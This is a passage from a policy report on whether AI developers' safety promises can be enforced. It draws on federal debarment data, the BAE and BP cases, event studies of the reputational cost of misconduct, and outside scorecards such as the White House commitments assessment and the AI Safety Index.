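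- Firm size is a judgment. The authors generally call a firm small if public sources show fewer than 100 employees or annual revenue below $10 million.

The standard download from the public list also shows only exclusions active on the day of the download. If the main series relies on it, the series would omit any suspension that an agency imposed and lifted within the year. This matters most for large companies, which have the lawyers and compliance staff to get a suspension lifted quickly.

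The official figures are much higher because they count each action officials take. The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee's *Section 873 Report to Congress* for fiscal 2023 lists 423 suspensions, 1,165 proposed debarments and 1,009 debarments across the 24 largest departments and agencies. That makes 2,597 actions, but a firm that went through all three stages in one year is counted three times. The totals also include people excluded from grants and loans, and Homeland Security alone accounts for 681 of the actions. The committee's count measures how much work officials did, while Robbins and Nguyen's is closer to the number of suppliers excluded, so the difference between the two is not meaningful.

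The official reports are also slow to appear. The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee issued its fiscal 2023 report on December 31, 2024, and that was still the newest report it listed in July 2026.

The fall to 258 may not have lasted. McAdams, Elling and colleagues wrote in February 2026, in *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting*, that exclusion had become more common under the Trump administration. Their examples are the Small Business Administration's suspensions of nearly 7,000 borrowers in Minnesota at the end of 2025 and then of more than 1,000 firms from a contracting programme for disadvantaged businesses. Suspension from one programme is narrower than a government-wide bar, and neither example involves a large contractor.

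The gap between small and large firms may have causes other than favouritism. There are many more small contractors, and a fraud by the owner of a ten-person company implicates the whole company more than a fraud by one manager implicates Boeing. Testing for favouritism would require comparing exclusion rates among small and large firms that committed similar misconduct, and neither series provides those rates.

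Two older figures come closer to that comparison. *FCPA Sanctions* (Stevenson and Wagoner, 2011) cites a study by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, which found that many of the 43 largest US contractors had repeatedly broken the law or engaged in misconduct between 1990 and 2002. Officials suspended one of them, for five days. The *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that only 2 of 427 concluded foreign-bribery cases had led to debarment, although most of the bribes were meant to win public contracts. The 427 were 263 individuals and 164 companies or other entities, so even if both debarments fell on companies, the rate for that second group was only about 1%. Because the OECD's cases come from many countries with different rules, they are strong evidence that exclusion rarely follows bribery but weak evidence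 about the United States.

### BAE Systems

BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, is the main case in Stevenson and Wagoner's argument. Britain's Serious Fraud Office suspected it of paying Saudi officials through shell companies to win orders for fighter jets. The office dropped its investigation after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop sharing intelligence and Prime Minister Tony Blair cited national security. US investigators continued, and on 1 March 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a $400 million criminal fine.

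BAE's offence was unusually similar to breaking a safety commitment. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to make false statements, including about its programme for complying with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. They did not charge it with bribery under that law. According to the Justice Department, BAE told US officials in 2000 that it would set up controls against bribery, then knowingly failed to do so. A case against an AI developer that falsely told the government it followed a safety framework might look much like this one.

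US agencies kept buying from the company after its plea. Stevenson and Wagoner report that it received more than $6 billion in federal contracts in the following year. The FBI, which had helped investigate the company, placed a $40 million order with it to protect the bureau's computer networks.

The $6 billion figure is based on $6.6 billion in awards for fiscal 2010, which began in October 2009, five months before the plea. Awards for the first eleven months of fiscal 2011 came to $3.7 billion. The total for the twelve months after the plea may therefore have been below $6 billion, but BAE clearly kept billions of dollars in US business.

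The fine alone was a weak deterrent. Prosecutors put BAE's gains from the payments at more than $200 million. With a gain of $200 million and a fine of $400 million, bribery pays on average whenever the chance of detection is below 50%. A three-year debarment would raise the cost of getting caught to $2.2 billion, assuming BAE earned a 10% profit on $6 billion a year of US contracts. Bribery would then pay only if the chance of detection was below about 9%. If officials would debar the company only one time in ten, the threshold would rise to about 34%. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect of debarment, since existing contracts could have continued, but it shows how much of the deterrent depends on officials' willingness to debar.

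US agencies seem to have had the power to exclude BAE and did not use it. That is more damaging than Stevenson and Wagoner's explanation, which was that charging false statements instead of bribery put BAE beyond the reach of debarment. The US regulation lists false statements among the causes for debarment, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and an agency can act without a conviction. The choice of charge probably mattered more in Europe, where EU law at the time required governments to exclude companies convicted of corruption.

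The government may have had a good reason to keep buying from BAE after its guilty plea. BAE's US business belonged to a Maryland-based subsidiary, BAE Systems Inc., and the Justice Department stated that none of the criminal conduct in the plea involved that subsidiary. Much of the contract money presumably went to it. If the subsidiary was honest and well run, buying from it was consistent with a test based only on whether the government can trust its supplier today.

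But the parent owned the subsidiary and profited from it. Excluding only the British parent would have cost BAE little, while excluding the subsidiary too would have harmed managers and workers who had done nothing wrong. Officials could have excluded both, because the law allows them to exclude an affiliate if they name it and give it a chance to respond. Protecting the buyer and deterring the parent called for different decisions, and the regulation favours protection. An AI developer that sold to the government through a separate, well-run subsidiary could benefit from the same distinction.

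### Too big to debar

Stevenson and Wagoner also describe how suppliers become too big to debar. Few firms can build a fighter jet or run a large military network, and a new supplier needs years and a lot of money to get started. Around 2011, one in four federal requests for proposals attracted only one bid, so removing a major contractor would have reduced competition further and probably raised prices. Debarment would also eliminate jobs and could upset allies who buy from the same firm. Officials foresee these consequences and settle for a fine, which contractors expect and treat as a business expense.

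There is stronger evidence that dependence affects decisions than the low number of exclusions. In the bribery cases against the German companies Siemens and Daimler, prosecutors wrote in their sentencing memoranda that they had considered the risk of debarment. US officials later told the OECD that in those two cases and BAE's, they had weighed the harm debarment might do to the public. But the head of the Justice Department's criminal division told the Senate that its settlements did not include language to prevent debarment. Both statements can be true, because a prosecutor who chooses a charge less likely to lead to debarment doesn't need such language.

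The Justice Department objected to making debarment automatic after a bribery conviction because companies would have less reason to report and repair their own misconduct if doing so led to exclusion anyway. Stevenson and Wagoner expected a greater risk of debarment to encourage reporting, since firms would come forward in the hope of leniency. These views are closer than they seem, because the threat of debarment encourages firms to report misconduct only if reporting makes debarment less likely. Officials therefore need to be free to spare a firm that cooperates, and firms need to believe that officials will exclude one that doesn't. Large contractors have good reason to count on that freedom but to doubt that officials would exclude them.

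### BP

BP's suspension is the best-known case of the US government excluding a very large company from contracts. An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010 killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. On 15 November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to charges including manslaughter and obstruction of Congress, and to pay $4 billion in criminal penalties. On 28 November the EPA suspended BP and some of its affiliates from new federal contracts, citing a "lack of business integrity". In February 2013 it separately barred the Houston office of the subsidiary that had pleaded guilty, under the Clean Water Act.

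BP lost the chance to win new fuel contracts and offshore oil leases. It had sold the US military more than $1 billion of fuel in fiscal 2011, but that was well under 1% of its annual sales of over $370 billion. The leases probably mattered more, because BP was one of the largest producers in the Gulf of Mexico and needed new areas to explore. Nobody can say exactly what it lost, since that depends on which bids it would have won.

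BP kept its existing contracts and its hundreds of leases in the Gulf, where it continued drilling and producing.

The company sued the EPA in federal court in Houston in August 2013. It argued that the agency had ignored its reforms since the spill and had excluded affiliates that had nothing to do with the accident. It also pointed out that the government had kept awarding it contracts for more than two years after the explosion, which made it hard to see why it had suddenly become untrustworthy. This was a good argument under the present-responsibility test. The British government filed a brief supporting the company.

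On 13 March 2014, the EPA lifted the exclusion through an administrative agreement, a settlement in which a firm avoids or ends exclusion by accepting reforms and monitoring. For five years, BP had to meet requirements on safety, ethics and corporate governance, and pay for an EPA-approved independent auditor to review its compliance every year. The EPA could take corrective action if BP broke the agreement. BP dropped its lawsuit, and within a week it was bidding for Gulf leases again.

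So governments can exclude even a very large contractor, and doing so can produce detailed reforms with someone to check them. It is much less clear that the suspension made BP safer. The spill eventually cost the company more than $60 billion, and its criminal plea separately required it to hire safety and ethics monitors. Those costs and conditions could explain any improvement after 2014, with the suspension adding little.

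BP's case also suggests that exclusion can come too late to prevent disasters. An explosion at the company's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and one of its pipelines leaked badly in Alaska in 2006, but the EPA acted only after a far worse accident and a guilty plea. Jeanne Pascal, an EPA lawyer who handled the agency's file on BP for years, told the news organisation ProPublica in 2010 that she had held back from debarring the company partly because the military relied on its fuel.

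BP's case may have gone differently from BAE's partly because a different agency made the decision. The EPA, which excluded BP, bought little from it and did not have to find another fuel supplier. The Defense Department was BAE's biggest US customer and would have had to replace the equipment and services it was buying if BAE had been excluded. Under the regulation, agencies with an interest in the same firm should agree on which of them will lead the case, and for a large supplier that choice could easily decide the outcome.

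### Reform before exclusion

Practitioners reply that the government often gets what it wants from large firms without excluding them. Robbins and Nguyen report that officials now talk to companies frequently before issuing any notice. To avoid exclusion, companies typically tell officials how they have improved their ethics and compliance programmes, and the threat of exclusion is "one of many catalysts" for these improvements. If so, a low number of exclusions could mean that the threat is working.

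The process usually starts with a pre-notice letter, which describes a firm's possible misconduct and requests a response. A lawyer for the firm then presents its reforms to the debarring official. If the official is satisfied, the matter ends, sometimes with an administrative agreement. The government publishes these agreements, which often require an outside monitor or the removal of people involved in the misconduct. It does not routinely publish the letters, so outsiders can see only part of the process.

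Robbins and Nguyen have inside knowledge of the practice, and their account is plausible, but they now represent contractors, who benefit from informal settlement. The official figures give their account limited support. In fiscal 2023, agencies sent 97 pre-notice letters and made 47 administrative agreements, and 37 potential targets made the first approach to the nine agencies that chose to report this number. All three numbers fell sharply from the year before, while exclusions rose by about 3%. If informal reform had been replacing exclusion, the letters and agreements should have increased. The practice may have grown since, particularly as the regulation now explicitly recognises pre-notice letters, but the committee has published nothing on the two years in which Robbins and Nguyen's count fell to its lowest level.

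The fall may also have more ordinary causes. Robbins and Nguyen mention staff cuts and the possibility that most contractors behave well. *Suspension And Debarment*, an earlier edition of the count by Robbins (2024), also notes that officials may be receiving fewer good referrals.

The number of exclusions can be the same whether threats of exclusion work or large contractors go unpunished. Suppose 100 large contractors commit serious misconduct and the public list shows two exclusions. Officials may have written to 60 of them about possible exclusion, after which 58 reformed convincingly and officials excluded the other two. Or officials may have written to only two and excluded both, while the other 98 carried on as before.

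Some evidence could distinguish the two:

- *What happened after each letter.* Agencies could publish how many letters they send to large firms and how each case ended, without naming the firms. Many letters followed by documented reforms would support the practitioners. Few letters would suggest that officials leave large firms alone.
- *When the reforms started.* A monitor appointed after the debarring official's letter may be a response to it. One that prosecutors had already demanded is not.
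- *Repeat offences.* If the threat works, firms that reformed under it should offend again less often than similar firms that only paid a fine.
- *The effect of dependence.* Impunity should be worst where the government has no alternative supplier. If sole suppliers reform as thoroughly as firms with several competitors, dependence matters less than Stevenson and Wagoner believed.
- *What happens when a firm breaks an agreement.* If officials never exclude a firm for this, other firms will eventually notice.

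The comparison by dependence is probably the most informative, and researchers could attempt it with the published agreements and contract data. Officials choose which firms get an agreement and may pick the ones most likely to behave, so researchers would have to account for that.

### How dependent the government is on AI developers

A threat to exclude an AI developer is more believable when more companies could do the same work and switching would cost less. The government has a much wider choice of suppliers for AI than for fighter jets. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for advanced AI. Excluding one would have left three, as well as other companies whose models are good enough for simpler jobs.

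The difficulty of switching models varies widely with the use. An agency that uses a model to summarize documents or draft emails can probably move to another within weeks, especially if it buys models through a cloud service that offers several. It would have to test the new model on its own documents, adjust its instructions and train some staff. A model is harder to replace in a system that runs on a classified network, connects to dozens of other programs and has passed a long security review. The new model needs its own approvals, and staff have to learn where it makes mistakes that the old one did not.

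An agency that spends $5 million a year on a developer's model would otherwise spend $15 million during a three-year exclusion. If switching to another model costs $2 million, the exclusion costs the agency about 13% of that amount. If switching costs $20 million, the figure is about 133%, and the agency head will look for compelling reasons to grant a waiver. An agency in that position depends on the developer because switching is so expensive, even though four companies sell something similar.

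The number of real alternatives could also shrink quickly. For example, if one developer's model is much better at finding software vulnerabilities, the agencies that defend government networks will not see the others as replacements, even if the lead lasts only six months. Those agencies would be the most likely to resist an exclusion, and the safety promises of a developer with such a lead also matter a great deal. An official also cannot exclude all four suppliers for skipping the same test.

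Exclusion would affect an AI developer sooner than a shipbuilder. Many software contracts last a year with options to renew, and agencies generally cannot exercise those options with an excluded firm, so an AI developer could lose most of its direct government business within a year.

An excluded developer might still be able to sell to the government indirectly. The regulation bars contractors from giving an excluded firm a subcontract above $45,000, but it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products. If a developer's standard model qualifies, a cloud provider or systems integrator could keep supplying it to agencies while the developer was barred from selling to them directly. An exclusion meant to keep an untrustworthy model out of government would then mostly change which company agencies bought it from. A supply-chain risk designation, a separate power that the Pentagon has used against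 Anthropic, is aimed more directly at the product.

The leading AI developers also depend less on government contracts than BAE did. About 95% of BAE's revenue in 2009 came from defence, so losing its government customers would have threatened its survival. The AI developers earn most of their money from businesses and consumers, and a $200 million contract spread over several years is small beside revenues in the billions. The government could probably manage without any one of them for ordinary office work, so a threat of exclusion is more believable than it was for BAE, but the developer would lose a much smaller share of its income. Exclusion would be a serious deterrent only if it also led private customers or investors to leave.

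## What misconduct costs firms in the market

When a listed company's misconduct becomes public, investors estimate the cost of lost trust. If they expect customers to leave or lenders to charge more, they pay less for the shares. Economists have used these price falls to measure reputational penalties since the early 1980s. The size of these penalties matters especially for AI developers because they depend little on government contracts.

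### How economists isolate lost trust

Economists call the method an event study. It has four steps:

1. *Date the news.* Find the day on which the public learned of the misconduct.
2. *Remove the movement of the whole market.* If a firm's shares fell 6% on a day when the market fell 1%, its abnormal return was −5%.
3. *Convert to money.* For a firm worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $500 million.
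4. *Subtract legal and repair costs.* If fines, damages and the cost of putting things right come to $200 million, the remaining $300 million is the estimated reputational penalty.

In the repeated-dealing model, this remainder corresponds to L × d/(1 − d), today's value of everything the firm will lose later because others trust it less.

When a firm has falsified its accounts, the part of its fall in value that corrects the overstatement must also be subtracted to find the loss from damaged reputation. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) gives the example of a firm with $100 of assets, which investors value at 1.5 times that amount, or $150. Its managers overstate the assets by $10, and the firm's value rises to $165. When the overstatement is revealed, the value should fall by $15 even if everybody trusts the firm as much as before, because investors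 are only correcting a mistake.

They applied the method to every case of financial misrepresentation that US federal authorities brought from 1978 through 2002. There were 585 firms, and 384 of them had enough share-price and accounting data for the full calculation. Those 384 lost 38% of their market value on average, adding up the falls on each day with an announcement about the case. In total, the losses break down like this:

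| Part of the loss | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | 5.0 | 3.3% |
| Class-action settlements | 8.6 | 5.6% |
| Correction of the false accounts | 37.4 | 24.5% |
| Remainder (lost reputation) | 101.5 | 66.6% |
| Total | 152.5 | 100% |

The paper puts the two legal items at 8.8% together, but its dollar figures give 8.9%. Either way, the reputational loss was about 7.5 times the legal penalties. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 firms, and the median fine was $890,000.

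When the truth came out, a firm lost each dollar by which it had inflated its market value, plus $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 in lost reputation. Suppose that a firm keeps the extra dollar if nobody catches it. Legal penalties alone would then deter it from cheating only if the chance of detection were at least 74%. Adding the reputational loss lowers that threshold to 25%.

Nobody knows how likely misconduct is to be detected. Karpoff and colleagues noted that there were about 40% as many enforcement actions as firms correcting their accounts, but that comparison leaves out false accounts that were never corrected.

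Besides lost trust, the remainder includes the time managers spend on the investigation, the cost of new controls and any unreported legal fees, and it is affected by every error in the other items. The main result still holds if those errors are fairly large, since the correction of the accounts would have to be about 3.7 times the estimate before the reputational loss disappeared. The losses varied a lot between firms, and for 78 of the 384 the estimated reputational loss was zero or negative.

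### When the victims are strangers

Investors and lenders rely on a firm's accounts, so a firm that falsifies them cheats people it deals with. Pollution mostly harms people who have no dealings with the firm, and the reputational penalty for it seems to be much smaller than for false accounts. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' share-price losses were about as large as their legal penalties, so reputation can explain little of the loss.

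According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova under the same title, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured share prices over two days around the first press report. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation and 1.58% when it reported formal charges. Where penalties were known, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million and the average bill for compliance or clean-up was $93.6 million, in 2000 dollars. Firms that ended up with larger fines lost more market value, but the type of harm made no clear difference.

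Subtracting legal penalties from share-price losses can give only a rough estimate of reputational loss. In the study, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of a firm's market value, while the average share-price loss was only 0.62%, so the remainder is negative. Rather than polluting having improved these firms' reputations, investors had probably already expected part of the cost, especially where the first press report was of a settlement. Without the settlement cases, reputation made up about 20.5% of the loss, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Pollution may therefore still carry a modest reputational penalty.

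Attitudes to pollution have changed since 2000, so the result could be out of date. To check this, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the original analysis, got the same result, and then applied the method to newer cases. In those cases share prices fell by less than before, and the average reputational penalty was again insignificant, even though the average legal penalty was higher. Flammer (2013) found that share prices fell significantly on news of environmentally harmful conduct between 1980 and 2009. This is consistent with the other two studies, which also found price falls, because a fall in price can reflect expected fines as well as lost trust.

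Accounting fraud and pollution differ in much more than their victims, so comparing them is a weak test. A better one would hold the regulator and the method constant. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, did roughly this with firms that British financial regulators had penalized. The British process also suits an event study, because the regulator makes a single public announcement that includes the full legal penalty. US cases often produce a series of announcements over several years, so researchers have to decide which days to count and how much investors already knew.

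Reputational losses in the British cases were nearly nine times the fines, and occurred only when the misconduct harmed customers or investors. In Armour, Mayer and Polo's 2011 working paper of the same title, fines for harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on share prices. Perhaps investors were relieved that the case was over, or had feared a larger fine.

### Why the victim matters

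Customers who learn that a firm cheated other customers have reason to expect the same treatment, so they will pay less, ask for guarantees or leave. When a refinery pollutes a river, its customers still get the same fuel as before. Some may leave out of disapproval, but the evidence suggests that too few do so to affect the share price much.

A firm can still lose a lot of money by harming third parties. BP did after its oil spill, largely because courts and governments forced it to pay. But if the law does not make a firm pay for such harm, the market mostly will not either. Armour, Mayer and Polo therefore argued in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties than for wrongs against customers and investors.

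Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, found that the reputational penalty for defence fraud was heavy only for smaller contractors. It should be heavy for any contractor that defrauds the government, because the government is its customer. Smaller contractors' share prices fell on press reports of investigations, indictments and suspensions, and they later lost government revenue. The more a firm depended on government contracts, the more it lost. Firms among the 100 largest defence contractors had negligible changes in both share price and government revenue.

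The gap in share-price losses remained after the authors controlled for firm size, the features of the fraud and whether the firm had offended before. The revenue figures make the result more convincing because they show that investors were right to expect little change. The most natural explanation is that the government could replace the smaller firms but not the larger ones, which would also explain why officials so rarely debar large contractors. However, the authors describe the top firms as "influential", and political influence could produce the same result even with no shortage of suppliers.

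So even cheating a trading partner seems to be costly only if the partner can go elsewhere.

### The cases that never come to light

All of these studies measure what happens to firms that get caught. The misreporting sample leaves out investigations that the authorities dropped, and the pollution sample comes from a single newspaper, which presumably favoured more newsworthy violations. If the worst cases are the most likely to become public, the average penalty for all misconduct is lower than the studies suggest.

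Selection can also make the measured losses too small. The firms with the most valuable reputations have the most to lose and are probably the least likely to cheat, so they would be underrepresented among offenders. The threat of losing reputation may therefore be strongest at firms that never appear in the data. About half of the 384 firms in the misreporting study also failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so the totals omit their later losses.

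Broken AI safety promises are harder to study than any of these offences because an event study needs a date on which investors learned the news, such as the day of a regulator's announcement. If a developer gradually reinterprets a promise of outside testing, the news may emerge over months through a technical report, a former employee's post and a few newspaper articles. There may also be no fine to subtract from the fall in the firm's market value.

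### Which kind of breach a broken AI promise is

The word "safety" covers promises that protect very different people. If the pattern from other industries holds, the market penalties should differ as well:

| Broken promise | Who bears most of the harm | Likely reputational penalty |
|---|---|---|
| To keep customers' data secure | Customers | Large, if they can switch |
| To report safety tests honestly to investors | Investors | Large, if the truth would have lowered the share price |
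| To protect the model itself from theft | The developer, and outsiders if the thieves misuse it | Moderate |
| To test whether a model helps make biological weapons | Outsiders | Small |

The penalty could be severe for a breach in the first two rows. In the misreporting study, reputation accounted for a larger share of the loss at firms that spent money on research or had large intangible assets such as patents, although the evidence for this was fairly weak. The share was also larger at firms with more debt, perhaps because lenders charge more once they doubt a firm's accounts. AI developers do a lot of research and need enormous amounts of outside money, so they have good reason not to cheat the people who provide it.

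The last row is the most worrying because it contains the promises meant to prevent catastrophes. Customers can protect themselves from a data breach by switching to another developer, but switching doesn't make them any safer from an engineered pandemic, since the untested model remains available to everybody else.

AI developers might face a larger penalty than polluters because the quality of an AI model is much harder to check than the quality of fuel, especially the model's security and its behaviour in unusual situations. A fuel buyer can easily test the product and learns little about it from a spill. But a bank that learns that its AI supplier skipped a promised weapons test might reasonably wonder what else the supplier skipped, including tests that protect the bank. The developer would then lose customers even over a breach that harms only outsiders. How often buyers reason this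 way is an open question, and the studies of polluters and British financial firms give little reason to count on it.

A stock-market listing could also turn some breaches that harm third parties into breaches against investors. A developer that falsely tells shareholders it completed its safety tests has misled people who trade with it. But false financial accounts hurt investors by overstating what a firm is worth, whereas a skipped test for weapons risks lowers a developer's value only if investors expect lawsuits, regulation or lost sales to follow. Without some legal liability for the harm, shareholders might hardly react to learning of the lie.

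Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that Anthropic's prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders who bought after reading such a general warning can hardly claim they were not told AI was dangerous, although they could still object if the company misreported a specific test.

### Developers with a share price

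Several leading developers now have traded shares, but few offer a clean test of what a broken safety promise costs. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft have traded for many years, and most of their value has come from businesses such as advertising and office software. SpaceX, which owns xAI and also has a rocket business, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If a broken promise destroys 10% of the value of an AI business that makes up a tenth of a company's value, the share price should fall by about 1%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary daily movement.

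Anthropic is a better subject because it sells little besides AI, but its shares have traded only since 19 November 2026 (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). They rose above $111 that day and then settled around $97, a drop of about 13% without any news of a broken promise. First days of trading are unusually volatile, but the drop was more than seven times the average fall after a pollution allegation.

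OpenAI was still private in early December 2026, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) described a listing as only a possibility. It therefore had no daily share price to show how investors reacted to its 2026 hacking incident or California's lawsuit. EconoTimes put the company's latest, reduced valuation target at $1.25 trillion, but private valuations change too rarely to attribute a change to a single event.

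The small number of AI incidents also makes their effect on share prices hard to detect. Suppose a developer's shares typically move 3% over two days for unrelated reasons. Averaged over 478 independent events, this noise shrinks to about 0.14 percentage points (3 divided by the square root of 478), so a true fall of 1.7% would be easy to detect. Averaged over ten events, the noise is still about 0.95 points, and a fall would probably have to be almost 2% to be statistically significant. An insignificant result from ten AI incidents would therefore be weak evidence that investors did not care.

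An incident that frightened investors about AI in general would also lower the share prices of developers that had kept their promises. Comparing the fall in the offender's share price with the fall in its rivals' would show whether investors punished the breach itself. That part of the loss is what gives a developer a reason to keep its promises.

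## Outside scorecards of AI companies' promises

Customers and investors can punish a broken safety promise only if they learn of it. Academics and campaign groups have tried to inform them with scorecards of AI companies. These scorecards are public, unlike current CPARS ratings, but there is no requirement to act on them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The text was three pages long, set no penalties and created no way to monitor compliance.

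Wang and colleagues assessed whether the 16 companies had kept their eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and scored every company on all 30.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts test models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | 3 | 35% |
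| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish each model's abilities, limits and test results | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
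| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges, and teach people about it | 3 | 35% |

The researchers counted only what the companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected each company's main documents and used an AI search tool to look for more. Two of them then independently scored every indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

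The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. Two people who each said yes to 53% of the indicators at random would agree about half the time, so 76% is only about midway between chance and perfect agreement. The team blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as "protecting children", which could refer to the images a model generates or to the age of its users. A customer has little chance of judging whether a company kept a promise if two researchers with the same documents often disagree about it.

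### How one score came about

The commitment on model weights includes "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. A company got the point if its own published documents showed that it had such a programme for its models or AI services. Four companies' scores show how this worked:

- *Anthropic* got the point because its safety framework mentions an insider-risk programme.
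- *OpenAI* got zero, with the note "No evidence found". The reference beside the note is an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". OpenAI may therefore have been building such a programme, but an article by somebody else could not earn it the point.
- *Nvidia* got zero. It sells insider-threat detection to other companies but had not clearly said that it uses it internally.
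- *Palantir* got the point automatically, because the researchers did not think it develops frontier models.

These scores do not show which company protects its models best. Anthropic only had to mention its programme, and the researchers could not check how well it works.

### The results for 2024

OpenAI had the highest total score, 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple had the lowest, 13%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than 15 months before it. The average was 53%, although the abstract Wang and colleagues published in October 2025 gives 52%.

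The abstract also gives an average score of 17% for the security of model weights, with 11 companies scoring zero. In the detailed scores, the average is 23% and ten companies score zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in the abstract's version and full marks by default in the detailed scores. In both versions, most companies had published nothing that met any of the three indicators.

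Automatic points raised other scores too. The labelling score reached 92% partly because half of the companies got full marks for having no models that generate sound or images. Seven of Palantir's 14 points were automatic. On the 23 indicators that applied to it, Palantir scored 30%, compared with 47% overall.

These scores cover 2024 and models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a buyer in December 2026 should not treat them as current.

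### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. For the first seven signers, the commitments also covered only models more powerful than the best then available, so a company with a weaker model could argue that they did not yet apply to it.

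Suppose that 60 of 100 companies run an insider-threat programme, but only 12 of them say so publicly. On a scorecard that credits only public statements, the other 88 companies score zero, though 48 of them (55%) have a programme. A zero lowers the chance that a company has a programme from 60% to just 55%. If 54 of the 60 disclosed their programmes, 46 companies would score zero, and only 6 of them (13%) would have a programme. A rule requiring disclosure could make the same scorecard far more informative, provided that companies told the truth.

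Scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a relevant step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's conduct. Showing this would require scores from before July 2023, and preferably scores for similar companies that never signed. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do so anyway. The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the first group's higher average reflects practices it already had rather than an effect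 of signing early.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers much more than promises. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It publishes the index twice a year. The July 2026 edition, which uses evidence up to 3 June, was still the latest in early December. In a two-page summary, the institute describes its aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

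The institute's staff gathered public evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

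| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades are harsher than the numerical scores because the institute seems to round down. A B− is worth 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B− than to the C+ it received. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and the full report lists its grade as a C+ in one place and a C in others. With rounding to the nearest grade, xAI and DeepSeek would each have a D− and only Mistral would fail.

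The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Yet Anthropic still has the highest grade, the same C+ as in December 2025. The index grades a company's practices against a fixed standard, so a company that retreats from an ambitious promise can easily outrank one that never made it. Averaging also reduces the effect of any single failure. If the panel had given Anthropic an F for its safety framework, its overall score would have dropped by about 0.45 to 2.21, just behind second-place OpenAI.

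The grades also don't distinguish companies that broke a promise from companies that never made one. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to develop safety frameworks, and neither had published one by June 2026. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published one either, but neither is among the 16 signatories that Wang and colleagues list. In the safety-frameworks domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while Mistral and DeepSeek got an F.

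Secrecy also limits the index. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It does not grade investment in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. The problem may be getting worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what they report.

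### Objections to the index

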